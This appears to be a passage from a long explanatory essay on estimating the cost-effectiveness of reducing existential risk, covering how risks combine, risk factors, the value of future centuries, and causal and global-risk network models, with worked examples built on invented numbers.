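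The reply added that the model was mainly meant to compare institutions with one another, that its makers had paid less attention to the absolute numbers, and that readers should treat those numbers with extreme caution. The misreading doesn't affect comparisons between institutions, because each gets the same $100 million and the order stays the same. It does matter when a funder compares the Office with something outside the model. At $100 million, reform removes 0.135 basis points per $1 million, close to the figure for sewage testing after subtracting the ministry's site. At $10 billion, it removes a hundredth as much per $1 million.

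The reader called the corrected estimate quite optimistic. The 50% figure is the most open to challenge, because a one-off $100 million would have to halve the danger from an office that many richer groups already try to influence.

### Training researchers and preparing for failed harvests

Field-building programmes, such as fellowships and student courses, try to bring more researchers into a field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI safety cost-effectiveness* is a collection of code for estimating what such programmes achieve for the money spent on them.

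The counterfactual is easier to study for a fellowship than for most existential risk projects. Sempere suggests comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who barely missed out, since the two groups should be similar. Most projects offer too few cases for this comparison, but a fellowship can pool several years of applicants.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $1 million trains 20 fellows and six of them then do AI safety research for five years each. Among applicants who just missed the cut, 15% do the same, so three of the six would probably have become researchers anyway. The programme therefore adds 15 researcher-years. At 0.03 basis points each, these remove about 0.45 basis points of total risk, three times as much as the AI safety application that hires researchers directly.

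However, this estimate leaves out the new researchers' salaries. In that application, $1 million bought five researcher-years, so 15 cost $3 million. With salaries included, $4 million removes 0.45 basis points, or 0.11 per $1 million, which is less than the 0.15 from hiring directly. The estimate without salaries, 0.45 per $1 million, is closer to the truth if employers have money but can't find suitable people. If good candidates already outnumber the jobs, even 0.11 is too high, because many of the fellows will take posts that someone else would have filled. The ranking therefore depends on the job market for researchers, which a funder can investigate without knowing anything about the size of the AI risk.

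Research on resilient foods has a different weak point. The organisation ALLFED looks for ways to feed people if a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter ruins harvests worldwide. Sempere considered ALLFED as a benchmark but found its research hard to model, because the benefit in a crisis depends on decision-makers hearing about the ideas and on someone else carrying them out.

Suppose that failed harvests contribute 50 basis points of existential risk this century, and that resilient foods would remove 30% of it, or 15 basis points, if the world used them. With a 30% chance that the ideas reach the right people and a 20% chance that those people then act, a $10 million research programme would remove an expected 0.9 basis points, or 0.09 per $1 million. If the two chances are 60% and 40%, the figure is 0.36 per $1 million. The programme ranks behind both the sewage-testing and the AI safety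 applications at 0.09, but well ahead of them at 0.36. A rehearsal with a government's emergency planners might help settle which estimate is right, whereas more laboratory work on the foods would add little evidence on that question.

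## How the gain depends on other risks and on later centuries

The sewage-testing estimate included a factor of 0.9, because AI may still destroy a world that has escaped a pandemic. The factor comes from treating survival as a product. If risks are independent, so that one of them striking would make the others no more or less likely, humanity has to survive each in turn, and

total risk = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × …

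where p1, p2 and so on are the separate risks. With a pandemic risk of 1% and an AI risk of 10%, the total is 10.9%. Because the terms are multiplied, a project's gain depends on all the risks it does nothing about. (Engineers use the same idea to measure how much one component matters to a machine.)

The effect is large when one of the risks is very high. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives the example of two independent risks, one of 10% and one of 90%, which combine to a total risk of 91%. Removing the first lowers the total to 90%, a gain of one point. Removing the second lowers it to 10%, a gain of 81 points. Removing the second risk, which is nine times as large as the first, therefore reduces the total risk by 81 times as much.

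This depends on how the risks relate. If they are mutually exclusive, no future contains both, the total is 100%, and removing either risk gains its full size. If they overlap completely, the larger risk would strike in every future where the smaller one does, so removing the smaller one gains nothing. In all three cases the larger risk comes first if both cost the same to remove. Now suppose it costs $1 billion to remove the 10% risk and $20 billion to remove the 90% risk:

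| How the risks relate | Total risk | Points gained by removing the 10% risk | Points gained by removing the 90% risk | Cost per basis point, 10% risk | Cost per basis point, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 100% | 10 | 90 | $1 million | $2.2 million |
| Independent | 91% | 1 | 81 | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Fully overlapping | 90% | 0 | 80 | no gain at any price | $2.5 million |

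Removing the smaller risk is more cost-effective than removing the larger one if the two are mutually exclusive, and less cost-effective otherwise. The ranking reverses in this way between the first two rows whenever the larger risk costs between 9 and 81 times as much to remove as the smaller one.

When Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks, the participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In one of the researchers' examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% makes overall survival 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead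 of separate projects with a price per unit of risk reduction. If they are right, funders should not be given a ranked list of projects.

The objection matters much less at the levels of risk most people estimate. A reader pointed out that one example from the study has risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which together leave less than a 0.1% chance of survival. Elga replied with milder cases. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first adds 10% more to the overall chance of survival than the same improvement in the second. If the chances are 80% and 99%, it adds 24% more. He agreed that the difference is modest when every survival chance is above 90%.

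For the two invented applications, the correction is tiny compared with the fivefold uncertainty in either estimate, and sewage testing still ranks higher. But if the AI risk is above about 26%, and a researcher-year still reduces it by 0.03 basis points, AI research ranks higher. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone should heavily discount every project that addresses a different risk.

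Projects affect each other's gains more when they target the same risk. If each of two safeguards would halve a pandemic risk of 100 basis points, the first removes 50 and the second only 25. A funder who estimated each one separately and added the results would expect to remove all 100.

The product also depends on how many risks the analyst lists. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers civilisations that face N independent threats and assumes that the fraction surviving each threat is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The prior chance of surviving them all is then 1/2^N, or about 3% for five threats. Splitting one threat into two would halve this chance even though nothing in the world had changed. It seems safer to estimate the total risk first and then divide it among the threats.

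### Conditions that raise several risks at once

Independence fails if one condition makes several catastrophes more likely. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord called such a condition a risk factor, and one that makes them less likely a security factor. He measured a risk factor by how much lower the total risk would be without it. His main example was war between great powers. He thought ruling it out for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 170 basis points, compared with the 10 basis points he estimated for climate change as a direct existential risk.

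Measuring gains as reductions in total risk puts risks and risk factors in the same unit. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a great-power war, which would raise the AI risk from 9% to 19% and the pandemic risk from 0.9% to 1.9%. Averaged over whether the war happens, the two risks are 10% and 1%. Ruling out the war lowers the total risk from 10.89% to 9.82%, a gain of 107 basis points. Eliminating the pandemic risk would gain only 89 basis points, even though the war causes no existential catastrophe by itself.

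A large risk factor can still offer poor leverage. In the example, reducing the chance of war by one basis point reduces existential risk by 0.107 basis points. To match sewage testing, a peace project would have to reduce the chance of war by 1.7 basis points per $1 million, which seems difficult in a field where governments already spend heavily. Ord made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, calling the idea of risk factors a dangerous observation because people might use it to justify generic work on things everyone already considers important, at the expense of neglected work on particular risks.

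Risk factors also overlap, so their shares of the total need not add up to 100%. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if there is a war and arms control has broken down. Preventing either condition removes the whole risk, so each factor accounts for 100% of it. Once one is prevented, preventing the other reduces the risk no further. A funder who supports projects against both and adds up their estimated effects counts the same risk reduction twice. If the factors also affect one another, the analyst needs a network model to trace the effects.

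### Programmes large enough to change the economy

A $1 million grant has no noticeable effect on the rest of the economy, but the spending Jones considered, 15.8% of GDP on AI risk alone, would. A government that faced several dangers on that scale could not judge each programme separately.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, worked out how to choose among programmes this large. In their model, catastrophes such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and floods strike at random, possibly many times, and each strike cuts consumption by some fraction. The benefit of averting a catastrophe is measured by society's willingness to pay, w, which is the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to avert it. The cost, τ, is the share they would have to give up. If there is only one catastrophe, society should avert it whenever w is larger than τ.

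Their simplest case with two catastrophes has only two dates, now and later. Each catastrophe is certain to halve later consumption unless society averts it. Averting each one costs 35% of consumption at both dates. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption at the two dates, so a given loss of consumption lowers welfare more when people are poorer.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
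|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would pay 40% to avert either catastrophe, and averting each one costs 35%, so each project passes the test on its own. Yet averting both is worse than averting only one. People would pay as much as 40% only because the other catastrophe threatens to leave them poorer. Once one catastrophe has been averted, they would pay only 33% to avert the other, which is less than the cost.

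The general rule converts benefits and costs into utility terms. With risk aversion η, which is 2 in the example,

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

and society should avert whichever set of catastrophes maximises

(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". If society is going to avert catastrophe 1, averting catastrophe 2 as well is worthwhile only if B2/K2 is greater than 1 + B1. In the two-date case, B2/K2 is 1.24 and 1 + B1 is 1.67, so averting catastrophe 2 as well is not worthwhile.

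Working down a ranked list can therefore lead to the wrong set of projects. In another of their examples, one large programme has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two smaller ones each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. Alone, the large programme scores 1.33 and each small one 1.28, so a planner who picks one at a time starts with the large one. Adding a small one raises the score to 1.39, but adding the other lowers it to 1.37, so the planner stops with the large programme and one small one. The two small programmes together would have scored 1.41. The planner may have to check every combination to be sure of finding the best set, and each extra project doubles the number of combinations.

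Many small programmes can have the same effect as a few large ones. If society faces many identical catastrophes, and would pay 2% to avert any one of them at a cost of 1.5%, it should stop after averting 17 when η is 2, and after six when η is 4.

Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven catastrophes, using numbers they describe as rough. With η at 2, society should avert the pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe, even though the benefit of averting each of the seven is greater than its cost. With η at 4, society should also avert the climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. This is because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and severe losses weigh more as risk aversion rises. Better data could not settle this ranking, because η is partly a value judgement.

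These results do not apply directly to extinction. A catastrophe in this model leaves people alive but poorer, so averting one makes it less urgent to avert the next. With independent extinction risks, averting one makes it more worthwhile to avert the others, because the people saved from those are then more likely to survive the century. Extinction also cannot simply be modelled as a total loss of consumption, because with η above 1 the loss of welfare would be infinite. The warning about costs also applies to extinction risks, but only for programmes that take a noticeable share of an economy.

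### The value of a safer century

Preventing extinction this century gives humanity a chance to reach later centuries, each with its own risks. The chance of long-term survival is therefore the product of the chances of surviving each century. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of natural hazards. If the risk had been 1% in each, the chance of getting this far would have been about two in a billion. Ord told 80,000 Hours that, by this reasoning, natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. There is no comparable record for engineered pandemics or AI.

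To value the future, a simple model that started with Ord gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − r)², and so on. The future is worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity does survive this century, the future is worth v/r, counting this century as well. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, so its gain is

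f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain does not depend on the risk r, because a higher risk gives the project more to remove but also shortens the future that the project protects. With f = 10%, the gain is 0.1v whether r is 10% or 1%. Even a project that eliminated this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value.

A permanent cut, by contrast, adds more value when the initial risk is lower. Reducing the risk r by a fraction f in every century raises the value of the future by (v/r) × f/(1 − f). If the risk falls from 10% to 9% in every century, the value of the future rises from 9v to 10.11v, a gain of 1.11v. The same proportional cut from 1% to 0.9% gains 11.1v.

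In the simple model, a pessimist about risk has no more reason than an optimist to fund a given proportional cut in risk that lasts one century, and less reason to fund a permanent one. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of saving. Parents who care about their children can disregard their own deaths when deciding how much to save, because the children will inherit the savings, but extinction leaves no heirs. People who come to believe extinction is more likely should therefore become more impatient, which makes it harder to persuade them to invest in preventing it.

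### Thorstad's objections and the time of perils

David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that many published estimates of the value of reducing risk are too high by several orders of magnitude. One of these estimates is by Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, or about 10^16 lives in all. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

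Thorstad first points out that this has to be an absolute reduction in risk, although people usually talk about relative reductions. He considers this a minor problem, since the two differ less when the risk is high, as many people in the field think it is.

Thorstad's main objection is that Bostrom's figure refers to cumulative risk over a billion years. If the risk per century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N, and here N is 10 million. At 10% per century, the chance of surviving that long is practically zero. Raising that chance by a millionth of a percentage point requires reducing the risk in every century to about two in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6, but the formula gives 1.8). This seemingly tiny change therefore requires cutting the risk per century by a factor of more than 50,000 and sustaining that cut for 10 million centuries. Thorstad recommends measuring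 risk per century because present actions mostly affect the present century. He also says such estimates leave out background risk, meaning all the other risks that remain, and assume that the population will stay large.

The arithmetic is sound, but it treats the risk as constant. The usual reply is the time-of-perils hypothesis that risk is high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. One commenter on Thorstad's post supposed that the risk is 10% in each of ten centuries and one in a million per century after that. Using Bostrom's billion lives per century, a relative cut of one part in 100 million in this century's risk then saves about 390,000 lives in expectation. The commenter's own figure, 1.4 million, is too high. If the risk stayed at 10% forever, the same cut would save f × v, or ten lives. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 5% chance of being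 true should still expect the cut to save about 19,000 lives, nearly all of them from the 5% case.

So the gain depends almost entirely on how likely the danger is to pass. *Critical review of The Precipice* quotes Ord's argument that the present level of risk is unsustainable, so this period must end soon, either because humanity brings the risk under control or because it destroys itself. At one in six per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is 16%, and the chance of lasting twenty is below 3%. A period of such high risk is therefore likely to be short, but this doesn't tell us how likely it is to end well. For that, humanity would need to reach existential security, which Ord, quoted in *What is existential security*, defines as a state in which "existential risk is low and stays low". Supporters point to ways of getting there, such as settling other planets or building AI that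 protects people, but nobody can test these in advance. A 5% credence that humanity will get there doesn't seem unreasonable, but it is a guess, and the value of the project is roughly proportional to it.

When the risk is unknown, the estimated risk can fall over time even if the true risk is constant. Suppose the risk per century is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The chance of extinction in the first century is 1/2. Given survival so far, it is 1/3 in the second century and 1/(n + 1) in the nth, because civilisations that have lasted a long time probably had a low risk all along. The expected length of the future is then infinite, but this does not increase the gain from a relative cut in risk that lasts one century. That gain is f × v at every level of risk, so its average is also f × v, because the worlds with the longest futures have almost no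 risk to cut. The gain becomes astronomical only if the risk in later centuries really is much lower than it is now.

### How long a reduction lasts

A Rethink Priorities report by Arvo Muñoz Morán extends the simple model. The extended model works in years instead of centuries and combines four paths for risk with five for the value of the future, giving 20 scenarios. It also varies persistence, which is how long a project keeps the risk down.

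One of its examples has an extinction risk of 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, followed by 0.01% a year until the world ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk is worth 28.6 times the value of the present year if the effect lasts five years, about 600 times if it lasts the whole century, and about 1,960 times if it lasts all 10,000 years. Extending the effect 20-fold, from five years to a century, multiplies the gain by 21 because the annual risk is still 0.22% in the added years, but extending it another 100-fold, to 10,000 years, only triples the gain.

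Muñoz Morán also found diminishing returns when risk and value are both constant, because humanity may not survive long enough to benefit from the later years of protection. He suspects that few projects have effects lasting more than 50 years, because political and technological change would weaken them and somebody else would probably have done the same thing eventually. The second reason can greatly shorten a project's counterfactual persistence. If a research grant only brings a solution forward by a few days, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the grant's effect lasts only those days, however long people use the solution.

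Persistence matters less than assumptions about the distant future. For a relative cut of 0.01% in risk, the value ranges from one ten-thousandth of a year's worth to two billion years' worth. The low figure is f × v again, with v as the value of a year instead of a century. The high figure assumes a time of perils and value that grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space. Under a time of perils, the result is 11 million times larger with cubic growth than with constant value. Adding a second dangerous period later reduces the value by only about a quarter.

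Even the largest of these values is finite, because the model keeps the risk at 0.01% a year after the time of perils. A commenter objected that this leaves a 10^−43 chance of surviving another million years, which practically assumes that a long-lived civilisation is impossible. Muñoz Morán replied that it also means a 99% chance of surviving any given century, which doesn't sound so pessimistic. Another commenter cited a guess that the long-run risk is one in a million per century. Since the value of survival is inversely proportional to this risk, using that guess would multiply the value by about 10,000 if the value of each century stayed constant.

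Assumptions about later centuries can change how a funder ranks existential risk against global health. The value of $3.5 billion per basis point, at $5,000 per life, counts only people alive today. If every century is worth as much as this one and the risk stays at 10%, survival is worth ten centuries and a basis point is worth about $35 billion. If the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, the figure is about $3.5 trillion. Sewage testing, at $5.6 million per basis point, beats malaria nets even if later centuries are ignored, but a project that costs $10 billion per basis point beats them only if later centuries count.

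Like any other change in the value of a basis point, this doesn't change the ranking of two projects that lower risk only during this century. The ranking can change if one project's effects last longer. Suppose the total risk this century is 10%. Project A cuts risk by a tenth for one century, while project B cuts risk by a fiftieth for ten centuries.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Basis points removed this century | 100 | 20 |
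| Gain if risk stays at 10% per century | 0.10v | 0.13v |
| Gain if risk falls to 0.1% after this century | 10v | 2.2v |

If the risk stays high, B is slightly better, although it removes only a fifth as much risk this century. If the danger passes, A is almost five times better, because nearly all of B's later protection covers centuries that are already safe. A is better on average for a funder who puts even a 5% chance on the danger passing, because the gains are much larger in that case. If few effects outlast 50 years, projects like B are rare, so funders can fairly rank most applications by the basis points of risk they remove this century.

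## Dependency networks among causes and risks

An analyst can work out by hand how a great-power war raises two risks, but this becomes impractical when dozens of causes affect one another, some of them in loops. The analyst can then draw a dependency network, a graph whose nodes are causes, risks or interventions and whose arrows give the size of each effect. A computer can use the network to calculate how an extra $1 million of spending would change the total risk, counting every path between them.

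Barry and Melchin built the Causal Networks Model in 2017 as summer research fellows at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The model developed from an idea of Owen Cotton-Barratt's and took about 14 weeks of full-time work. They wanted to estimate the indirect effects of donations. For example, cash transfers to very poor people raise incomes, which tends to lower birth rates and so changes the size of the population. The model's nodes represent funding, intermediate quantities such as income per head in the poorest countries, and outcomes such as years of healthy life or the chance of an existential catastrophe before 2050.

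### How the matrix works

The number on each arrow is a differential, an elasticity, or a mix of the two. A differential is the change in one quantity per unit change in another. If a bednet costs $3, an extra dollar buys a third of a net. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity per 1% change in another. Barry and Melchin assumed that half the funding of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, comes from the effective altruism movement, so 1% more members means 0.5% more funding. A mixed number gives the absolute change in one quantity per 1% change in another. The foundation distributed about 12 million nets in 2016, so 1% more funding pays for about 120,000 more nets.

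The arrows go into a matrix M, a table with a row for each cause and a column for each effect. If 600 nets save one life, the matrix for the bednet chain is:

| | Funding ($) | Nets | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding ($) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Nets | 0 | 0 | 1/600 |
| Lives saved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A donation of $1,800 is a starting change of (1800, 0, 0). Multiplying it by M gives (0, 600, 0), the nets that the money buys. Multiplying again gives (0, 0, 1), the life that the nets save, and a third multiplication gives zeros. The sum of all the steps, (1800, 600, 1), is the total effect. In general,

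total effect = starting change × (I + M + M² + M³ + …) = starting change × (I − M)^-1

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

For three nodes in a row this is a laborious way to divide by 1,800, but the same formula also handles feedback loops. In Barry and Melchin's example, spending on outreach rises in proportion to the movement's membership, and 1% more outreach raises membership by 0.5%. A donor now adds 20% to outreach. Membership rises by 10%, the new members add 10% to outreach, this adds another 5% to membership, and so on:

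- outreach money: 20% + 10% + 5% + … = 40%
- membership: 10% + 5% + 2.5% + … = 20%

The sums are finite because each trip around the loop halves the change. The loop's gain g is the product of its weights, here 1 × 0.5, and the loop multiplies the initial change by 1/(1 − g). The multiplier is 5 for a gain of 0.8 and 10 for a gain of 0.9, so a modest error in a strong loop's gain can double the answer.

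Barry and Melchin note that the formula works only if changes die out as they go around the loops. If the gain is 1.2, the changes grow forever, but the inverse matrix still exists and the multiplier comes out as −5. A spreadsheet would then show that increasing outreach funding by 20% reduces it by 100%. Checking each loop separately isn't enough, because two loops through the same node, each with a gain of 0.6, together feed back 1.2 times the original change. The changes die out exactly when every eigenvalue of M (a number that measures how much repeated multiplication by M stretches or shrinks a change) has an absolute value below 1.

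### A 70-fold gap in the results

With the model's default settings, Barry and Melchin estimated that $1 million would cut existential risk by 0.13 percentage points if spent on policy and strategy, 0.05 if spent on research, and 0.03 if spent on outreach about the far future. They assumed a total existential risk of 7% by 2050.

| Use of the money | Basis points per $1 million | Cost per basis point | Spending that would remove all 7% |
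|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and strategy | 13 | $77,000 | $54 million |
| Research | 5 | $200,000 | $140 million |
| Outreach | 3 | $333,000 | $233 million |

These prices are extraordinarily low. Sempere's most demanding threshold was about $4.6 million per basis point, and the invented sewage-testing project costs $5.6 million.

A footnote to the findings contains a separate calculation for research. It assumes that 10,000 researchers working for a decade could halve the 7% risk, so each of the 100,000 researcher-years removes 0.000035 percentage points. At $50,000 per researcher-year, $1 million buys 20 researcher-years and removes 0.0007 percentage points, or 0.07 basis points. The model's default result is about 70 times larger.

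The write-up does not explain the gap. A reader who found the default figures suspiciously high thought $50,000 was too low for a researcher-year, perhaps by a factor of ten. Correcting this would widen the gap, because $1 million would buy fewer researcher-years. The reply was that the low cost partly offset another simplification, since a researcher added now probably achieves far more than the average researcher in a field of 10,000.

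That could close the gap in principle. If returns are logarithmic and the field had put in only about 230 researcher-years so far, the next researcher-year would achieve roughly 70 times the average of the following 100,000. But Barry and Melchin did not say they set the model's weights this way. They had already found a fair number of mistakes of a few orders of magnitude, by their own account, so the gap may come from another.

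The gap determines whether a funder should rank research above sewage testing. At 5 basis points per $1 million, research beats sewage testing by a factor of 28, but at 0.07 it loses by a factor of 2.6. An error shared by all three uses in the table would not change their order, but there is little reason to trust that order anyway. Barry and Melchin called the values that put policy first very uncertain and quite arbitrary, and nearly all the effect of outreach comes through the same policy node.

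### Climate change as a link between causes

A network can also reveal side effects that separate estimates would miss. In this one, many of them involve greenhouse gases. Barry and Melchin looked at a campaign affecting 80 million hens a year, which persuaded companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Cage-free eggs cause 15–25% more emissions, so the switch adds about 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They very roughly estimate that for each year of these added emissions, people will lose 500 years of healthy life before 2050.

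They also connected emissions to existential risk. Barry and Melchin, in *Causal Network Model IV*, started from a 10% chance of at least 6°C of warming by 2100 under medium to high emissions. They gave such warming a chance of more than 20% of effectively destroying the world economy, and thought that humanity might then never recover. They considered a total below 0.1% hard to defend. A 5% chance of no recovery would give exactly that figure:

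10% × 20% × 5% = 0.1%, or 10 basis points

Toby Ord's estimate for climate change as a direct risk is the same size. Barry and Melchin concluded that anything that increases emissions without otherwise reducing existential risk probably does significant harm, and that this could include donations to global poverty charities.

The first and second factors are open to challenge. A commenter argued that 6°C of warming would probably take more than 150 years, because the oceans absorb much of the heat, and that by then people may well have the technology to remove carbon dioxide. *Climate change and longtermism* cites models in which 4°C of warming does damage equivalent to about 5% of world GDP, while incomes still rise by several hundred percent this century. These results make the 20% figure look high, though they don't rule out collapse at 6°C.

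Even if all three factors are right, the link is too weak to matter for most rankings. If humanity emits 4 trillion tonnes this century and each tonne contributes equally to the 10 basis points, a year of the egg campaign adds about a millionth of a basis point. Barry and Melchin suggested that someone very sceptical of existential risk research might reduce existential risk most cheaply by funding meat substitutes, which in their model cut emissions for 2 cents a tonne. On the same assumptions, $1 million spent that way prevents 50 million tonnes of emissions and removes about 0.0001 basis points. Even if the climate risk were ten times higher and each extra tonne were ten times as dangerous as the average tonne, the figure would be only about 0.01, compared with 0.18 for sewage testing.

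### What linearity and the lack of time cost

The model is linear, so $10 million always has ten times the effect of $1 million. Barry and Melchin acknowledged that real returns diminish, and warned users about entering large sums. For example, under the default weights, spending $54 million on policy and $140 million on research would together remove 14 percentage points from a risk of only 7%. The weights are local slopes, which may be reasonable for a small grant, but a funder can't use them to decide when to stop spending.

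A linear network also can't represent two causes that work only in combination. For example, resilient foods save lives only if somebody has developed them and officials know about them, but in a linear network each condition would help by a fixed amount even without the other. A Bayesian network can represent the combination because each node's probability depends on the nodes pointing to it, but it doesn't allow loops.

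The Causal Networks Model also leaves out timing. It takes spending in 2017 as input and gives results for 2050, without showing when each effect happens. The formula adds up every trip around a loop, including those that would finish after 2050. If a loop has a gain of 0.9 and each trip takes five years, only about half of its total effect has arrived by then. The order of events matters even more for risk. A programme that places informed people in senior government jobs by 2045 does nothing about a catastrophe in 2035, yet the network would still count its full effect. Barry and Melchin listed the interaction of outreach with time-dependent causes among the effects they could not capture, and they knew of no plans to develop the model further.

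### Cascades in the global risk network

Barry and Melchin had to guess many of their weights. Physicists and computer scientists at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tried instead to use past events to estimate the links between risks. They started with a map that the World Economic Forum draws from a survey of experts.

*Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018) describes how the World Economic Forum maps the connections between global risks. The Forum asks each expert to name three to six pairs of strongly connected risks. To weight a link, it divides the number of experts who named the pair by the number who named the most popular pair, then takes the square root. A pair named one-hundredth as often as the most popular one therefore gets a tenth of the top weight. The links have no direction, so they don't show which risk causes the other.

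The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) still includes a map of the connections between risks, and draws on more than 1,300 experts. According to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, the experts chose inequality as the most interconnected risk for the second year running, followed by economic downturn.

*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) turns the 2013 map into a simulation of cascades among 50 risks, from cyber attacks to water shortages, joined by 515 links. In any month, each risk is either active or inactive. The researchers compare the activation of risks to house fires in a city, where some fires start by themselves and others spread from burning neighbours.

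The experts had scored how likely each risk was to occur within ten years, on a scale from 1 to 5. Szymanski and colleagues converted the average score L into p = (L − 1)/4. For a risk with n active neighbours, the monthly probabilities are

chance of becoming active = 1 − (1 − p)^(α + nβ)

chance of staying active = 1 − (1 − p)^γ

Here α controls how often risks start on their own, β how strongly active risks set off their neighbours, and γ how long risks last. To estimate them, the researchers searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia, and marked each risk as active or inactive in each of the 156 months from 2000 to 2012. They then chose the values that made this history most probable (maximum likelihood). The monthly values are α = 0.00304, β = 0.00117 and γ = 3.56.

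The table applies these values to a risk that experts score at 3 and one they score at 4. The last row assumes 20 neighbours that each have a score of 3 and can become active only through the risk in question.

| | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of becoming active, no active neighbours | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Monthly chance with ten active neighbours | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Average duration once active | 12 months | 138 months |
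| Other risks that one episode sets off | 0.17 | 2.0 |

Szymanski and colleagues call the quantity in the last row contagion potential. Severe income disparity had the highest contagion potential, followed by chronic fiscal imbalances, rising greenhouse gas emissions, water supply crises and failure to adapt to climate change. In simulations, an average of 13.8 risks were active at a time, and income disparity was active 90% of the time. When the researchers started a cascade with a single water crisis and prevented any risk from starting on its own, the cascade still had more than a 1% chance of lasting over 800 years.

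Adding the links improved the fit. The best version without them had a log-likelihood of −420.1, against −415.6 with them, a difference significant at the 0.01 level. The version without links also had only 10.75 risks active on average. The experts' likelihood scores improved the fit much more than the links did. A version that used no expert data had a log-likelihood of −437.1, so adding the likelihood scores gained 17 points and adding the links gained another 4.5. Weighting the links by the number of experts who chose them did not improve the fit.

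The network also added little to the ranking. Sorting the risks by the experts' likelihood scores alone gives the same top four as sorting by contagion potential and changes only the fifth. This is because, as the table shows, a risk with a higher score lasts much longer and so has more time to spread. The experts had not estimated how long any risk would last, so this relationship comes from the researchers' choice of formula.

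Finding leverage on existential risk also requires knowing how bad each activation is and what it costs to prevent. Contagion potential counts every activation equally, so a new problem with orbital debris counts as much as a pandemic. It does not measure how much expected harm would fall if a risk were switched off, which engineers call Birnbaum importance. Most of the 50 risks are chronic problems that nobody expects to end civilisation.

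### How much history the fit needs

The historical data used to fit the model depend on many choices about when a risk counts as active. Niu and colleagues, who extended the data to 2016, marked income disparity as active when the richest 1% of Americans received more than 20% of all income. They counted the hurricane season as a risk event every year from May to December. A different income threshold could have changed how persistent the top-ranked risk appeared.

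The list of risks also changed between 2013 and 2017, as about 20 risks disappeared or merged into others. Income disparity was no longer listed after 2014, which Niu and colleagues attribute to the recovery of the world economy. They also excluded some technology risks, such as unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology and of new life science technologies, mostly because these had not yet happened. For existential risk, this is the method's most serious limit, because a catastrophe that has never happened is inactive in every month of the record. Fitting the model to that record cannot show whether the catastrophe is impossible or merely rare.

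For risks that do occur, more historical data improves parameter estimates, but slowly. Lin, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*, simulated fires in an artificial city of 56 houses, using parameters they had chosen. They generated 50 histories at each of several lengths, from 100 to 6,400 time steps, and tried to recover the parameters from each history. The typical error was inversely proportional to the square root of the history's length, so halving the error took four times as much data. For the global network, halving the error would take 52 years of data instead of 13, but the list of risks has never stayed the same for even five years.

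The errors were largest for α and β. An observer sees that a house has caught fire but not whether the fire came from next door, so an overestimate of one parameter can hide an underestimate of the other. The typical error in α was about 7% with 6,400 steps and, by the square-root rule, would be about 40% with 156. β appears similarly uncertain in the global data, because a gain of 4.5 in log-likelihood puts it only about three standard errors above zero.

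A funder needs to know how many risks start on their own and how many are triggered by other risks. Reducing income disparity could prevent activations across a large part of the network if most are triggered by other risks, but it does nothing for the other 49 risks if most start on their own. The data constrain the total number of activations better than this split, but the total is the same in both cases.

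Lin and colleagues also tested the global network. They used the fitted model to generate artificial histories of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, refitted it to each, and found that predictions became more consistent as the histories grew longer. The test shows that the method can recover the model's parameters if the world works as the model assumes, but it cannot show that the world works that way.

### Counting arrows

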